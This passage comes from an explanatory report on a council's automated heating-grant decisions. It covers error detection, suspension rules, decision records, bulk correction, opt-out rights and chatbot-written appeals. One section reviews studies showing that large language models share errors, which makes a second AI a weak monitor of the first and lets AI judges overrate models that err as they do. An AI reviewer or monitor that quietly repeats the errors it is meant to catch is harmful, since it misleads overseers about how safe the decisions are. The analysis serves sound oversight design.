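Suppose the council receives 300 requests a year and 45 come from tenants with the new letter. These tenants make up 1% of applicants but 15% of requests, a ratio of 15. They may be quicker to complain than other applicants. Dai and colleagues allow for this by dividing the ratio by the largest factor by which the group could plausibly overreport. If the tenants make at most 1.25 times as many requests per wrongful refusal as the average applicant, their true rate of wrongful refusal is at least 12 times the average.

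The test works badly for people who rarely complain. If only three of the 900 tenants made requests, those three requests would be just over 1% of the total, about the same as the tenants' share of applicants, and the test would probably find nothing.

To find faults quickly, the council could check 75 random decisions a week, for £11,700 a year. It would have a 95% chance of seeing its first misread letter within four weeks and its third within a little over eight. By then the program would have wrongly refused about 145 tenants. Checking is therefore worthwhile, even though the routing rule would never have sent these files to an officer individually.

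### Stopping the program and reopening its decisions

The council should decide in advance how many errors from the same cause will trigger action. Suppose another 2% of the program's decisions are wrong for unrelated reasons, spread evenly over 30 causes. In a sample of 630 decisions, there is a 24% chance that at least one of these causes will produce three or more errors by coincidence. The chance of four or more is only about 3%, but if the council waited for four, it would miss the misread letters 13% of the time.

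The best response to three similar errors is to investigate the same day, because a false alarm takes only an hour or two of someone's time. An officer could compare the three letters and see the cause. If the errors share a cause, or the council cannot rule that out by the end of the day, a named official should suspend automatic refusals based on that kind of letter. The official must be able to do this without permission from the supplier or a manager with a processing target.

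A narrow suspension would send about 17 refusals a week to officers, at a cost of £52. The program could still approve tenants with the letter, just as Canada's visa software approves eligibility but leaves refusals to officers. Stopping the whole program would send officers another 1,730 files a week, nine times their usual load, so an official whose only option is a complete shutdown will probably hesitate to use it.

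The council must be able to find the decisions before anyone can reopen them. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a system record the information it received, the relevant circumstances and the program version for each decision. Finnish law requires similar records. The paper also recommends translating the law into precise conditions that a computer can check, such as "refuse a letter as expired only if its expiry date has passed". When someone disputes a decision, the office can test whether the program met these conditions.

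This test would miss the council's fault if it started from the extracted date. The program extracted the wrong date and then applied the rule to it correctly, so all 900 refusals would pass. The council has to keep the image of each letter and check the extraction too. Aler Tubella and colleagues acknowledge that such thorough record-keeping can conflict with privacy, so the council would also need to set a date for deleting the images.

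Confirming a shared cause should automatically start a search for similar cases, even if no one else has asked for reconsideration. With good records, an official could list every refusal in which the program used the new letter's issue date as its expiry date. A cautious search might also include other letters with dates in the same place. Suppose the list contains 1,400 refusals, made up of the 864 uncorrected mistakes and 536 correct decisions. It must include the nine tenants whose refusals an officer had confirmed, because those refusals are still wrong even though the requests were closed.

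Officers could review all 1,400 files for £4,200. The routing rule supports doing so, because 62% of these files are wrong, far above the 7.5% threshold. Or they could run a corrected version of the program and check only a sample of its answers. Either way, the council should pay the tenants without waiting for them to apply again, as Britain did with its underpaid pensioners.

Bulk correction would cost about £5 for each of the 864 tenants, not counting the grant or the repair to the program. If each request for reconsideration cost £79.59, as a British benefit reconsideration did in 2015, the council would spend about £99 for each of the 36 refusals it corrected through requests. A request about a heating grant should be cheaper to handle, but probably not 20 times cheaper.

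### A second AI as the reviewer

The council might try to save money by using a second AI to reconsider refusals or check the samples. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that it is unsafe to assume two models make independent errors, even if they come from different companies, so the second AI might not catch most of the first program's errors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models tended to share more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models, matching each with others of similar ability from different developers, and also found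 that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested more recent models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) on choosing the better of two AI responses. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

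A correlation of 0.56 greatly weakens a second check. If two models are each wrong 8% of the time, the second will repeat about 60% of the first one's errors, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. An agency that relied on their agreement would think its decisions much safer than they were.

Adding more models doesn't help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models shared so many errors that together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Changing the wording made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, 21 combinations of models and instructions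 were worth about 2.6 independent votes.

People also share errors, and Kohli estimated that ten human annotators provided the equivalent of four to six independent votes on the same kinds of question. The right answer in these tests was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

None of these studies used benefit applications, and an average correlation is weak evidence about a particular fault. A second model will probably either misread nearly all of the redesigned letters or read nearly all of them correctly. If it reads them correctly, it could find the fault much sooner than checking a small sample would, because it can check all 90,000 decisions. The council could therefore use it to find disagreements and send those to an officer, but should not treat agreement as proof that a decision is right.

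A less similar model may find more errors but also raise more false alarms. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the leading models' errors were only weakly correlated (0.07) with those of smaller, openly available models, but the smaller models were right only about 66% of the time. At those rates, the two models would disagree on about a third of the council's files, and reviewing the disagreements would cost more than £90,000. Smaller models might do much better on simple forms, so the council should test them on its own files.

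It should also test the second model on files in which officers have found errors. If the model repeats most of those errors, it is a poor reviewer even if its overall accuracy is high. The second model also cannot replace officers in measuring the first program's accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models that were less accurate than the judges themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake.

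The council should therefore keep a human officer for reconsideration, at least for any request it rejects. A second AI could approve straightforward requests, such as those where the applicant has supplied a missing bank statement.

### When chatbots write the requests

A chatbot can write a persuasive request for reconsideration in seconds. If half of the 18,000 people the program refuses used one, the council would receive 9,000 requests a year instead of 300. At 30 minutes each, officers would need 4,500 hours to answer them instead of 150. The right to reconsideration works because few people use it, so this increase could cause delays of several years.

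But with more requests, officers would also correct more mistakes. If half of the 900 tenants with the new letter made a request, they would correct 360 refusals instead of 36. Some people who struggle to write a formal letter would get help for the first time. The council therefore shouldn't reject requests because a chatbot wrote them, or introduce a fee that discourages poor applicants as well as careless ones.

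The council would do better to make requests depend less on the applicant's writing. The online form could show the program's reason, the date it extracted and the letter, then ask the applicant which of them is wrong. This would take an applicant less time than using a chatbot, and would give officers a specific point to check instead of three pages of argument. The council could also group the requests by reason and document. Once officers had confirmed a fault in a few letters, bulk correction would resolve the other requests about it, along with the cases of affected tenants who hadn't made a request.

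A flood of requests could still make common causes harder to find. If a popular chatbot tells everyone to claim that the program misread a date, that complaint will become common whether or not it is true. The statistical test depends on how often people complain when there was no error, so the council would have to recalculate how many complaints count as unusual. It should also count confirmed reversals separately from complaints. If it can't answer all 9,000 requests promptly, officers could decide a random sample of 300 first and use the results to look for faults.

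However, the sample shouldn't determine who waits longest. Someone with no heating needs an early answer even if her request is not in the sample. Another option is to pay everyone who asks, since £40 may be less than the cost of a full reconsideration, but this would stop working once people noticed that they only had to ask.

### A right to opt out

The council could let people choose a human decision from the start, instead of offering reconsideration after a refusal. Martin, Daniel Ho and colleagues argue that an absolute right to do this can harm other applicants. They were responding to a 2023 White House proposal for AI that affects people's rights, which included an opt-out "where practicable". If even software that checks forms for blank boxes counted as AI, and many people opted out, an agency would have to run two systems. The extra work could delay decisions for everyone, including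 people who urgently needed a payment.

Martin and colleagues compare AI with the service that claimants actually receive, rather than with a careful official who has plenty of time. Before the pandemic, American states paid 97% of new unemployment claims on time. When applications surged, the share fell below 60%. In 2022, people made the decisions to refuse food benefits, and nearly half of those refusals were wrong or did not give proper notice. They therefore want the safeguards to depend on the risk of each use. A tool that turns a scanned form into text needs fewer safeguards than a program that refuses a claim.

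If 20% of the people whose files would go to the heating office's program opted out, officers would receive 18,000 files on top of the 10,000 that the routing rule already sends them. Reviewing the extra files would cost £54,000. Without more staff, officers would need almost three years to decide one year's files, and the difficult cases that most needed an officer would wait in the same queue.

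The opt-out would still prevent some harm. If 20% of the tenants with the new letter opted out, officers would review 180 of their applications and probably approve most of them, far more than the 36 refusals corrected through reconsideration. But the weekly sample would cost less than a quarter as much and would probably reveal the fault within about two months, so the council could correct it for everyone.

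Martin and colleagues do not estimate how many people would opt out, and their argument is weaker if few would. It also applies only to an absolute right to opt out of every use of AI. The council could offer a limited right, letting the program approve people who have opted out but sending any refusal to an officer. If 20% of the 18,000 people the program would refuse had opted out, officers would receive 3,600 more files, at a cost of £10,800. The 180 tenants would still have their applications read by a person.

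The council could go further and have officers decide all 18,000 refusals, for £54,000. The misread letters alone make 5% of those refusals wrong, which is below the 7.5% threshold that applies if each wrongful refusal costs £40. If the council values the harm to a person without heating at more than £60, the threshold falls below 5% and officers should read every refusal. But the council will not know about this 5% until an officer or applicant notices the misread letters.
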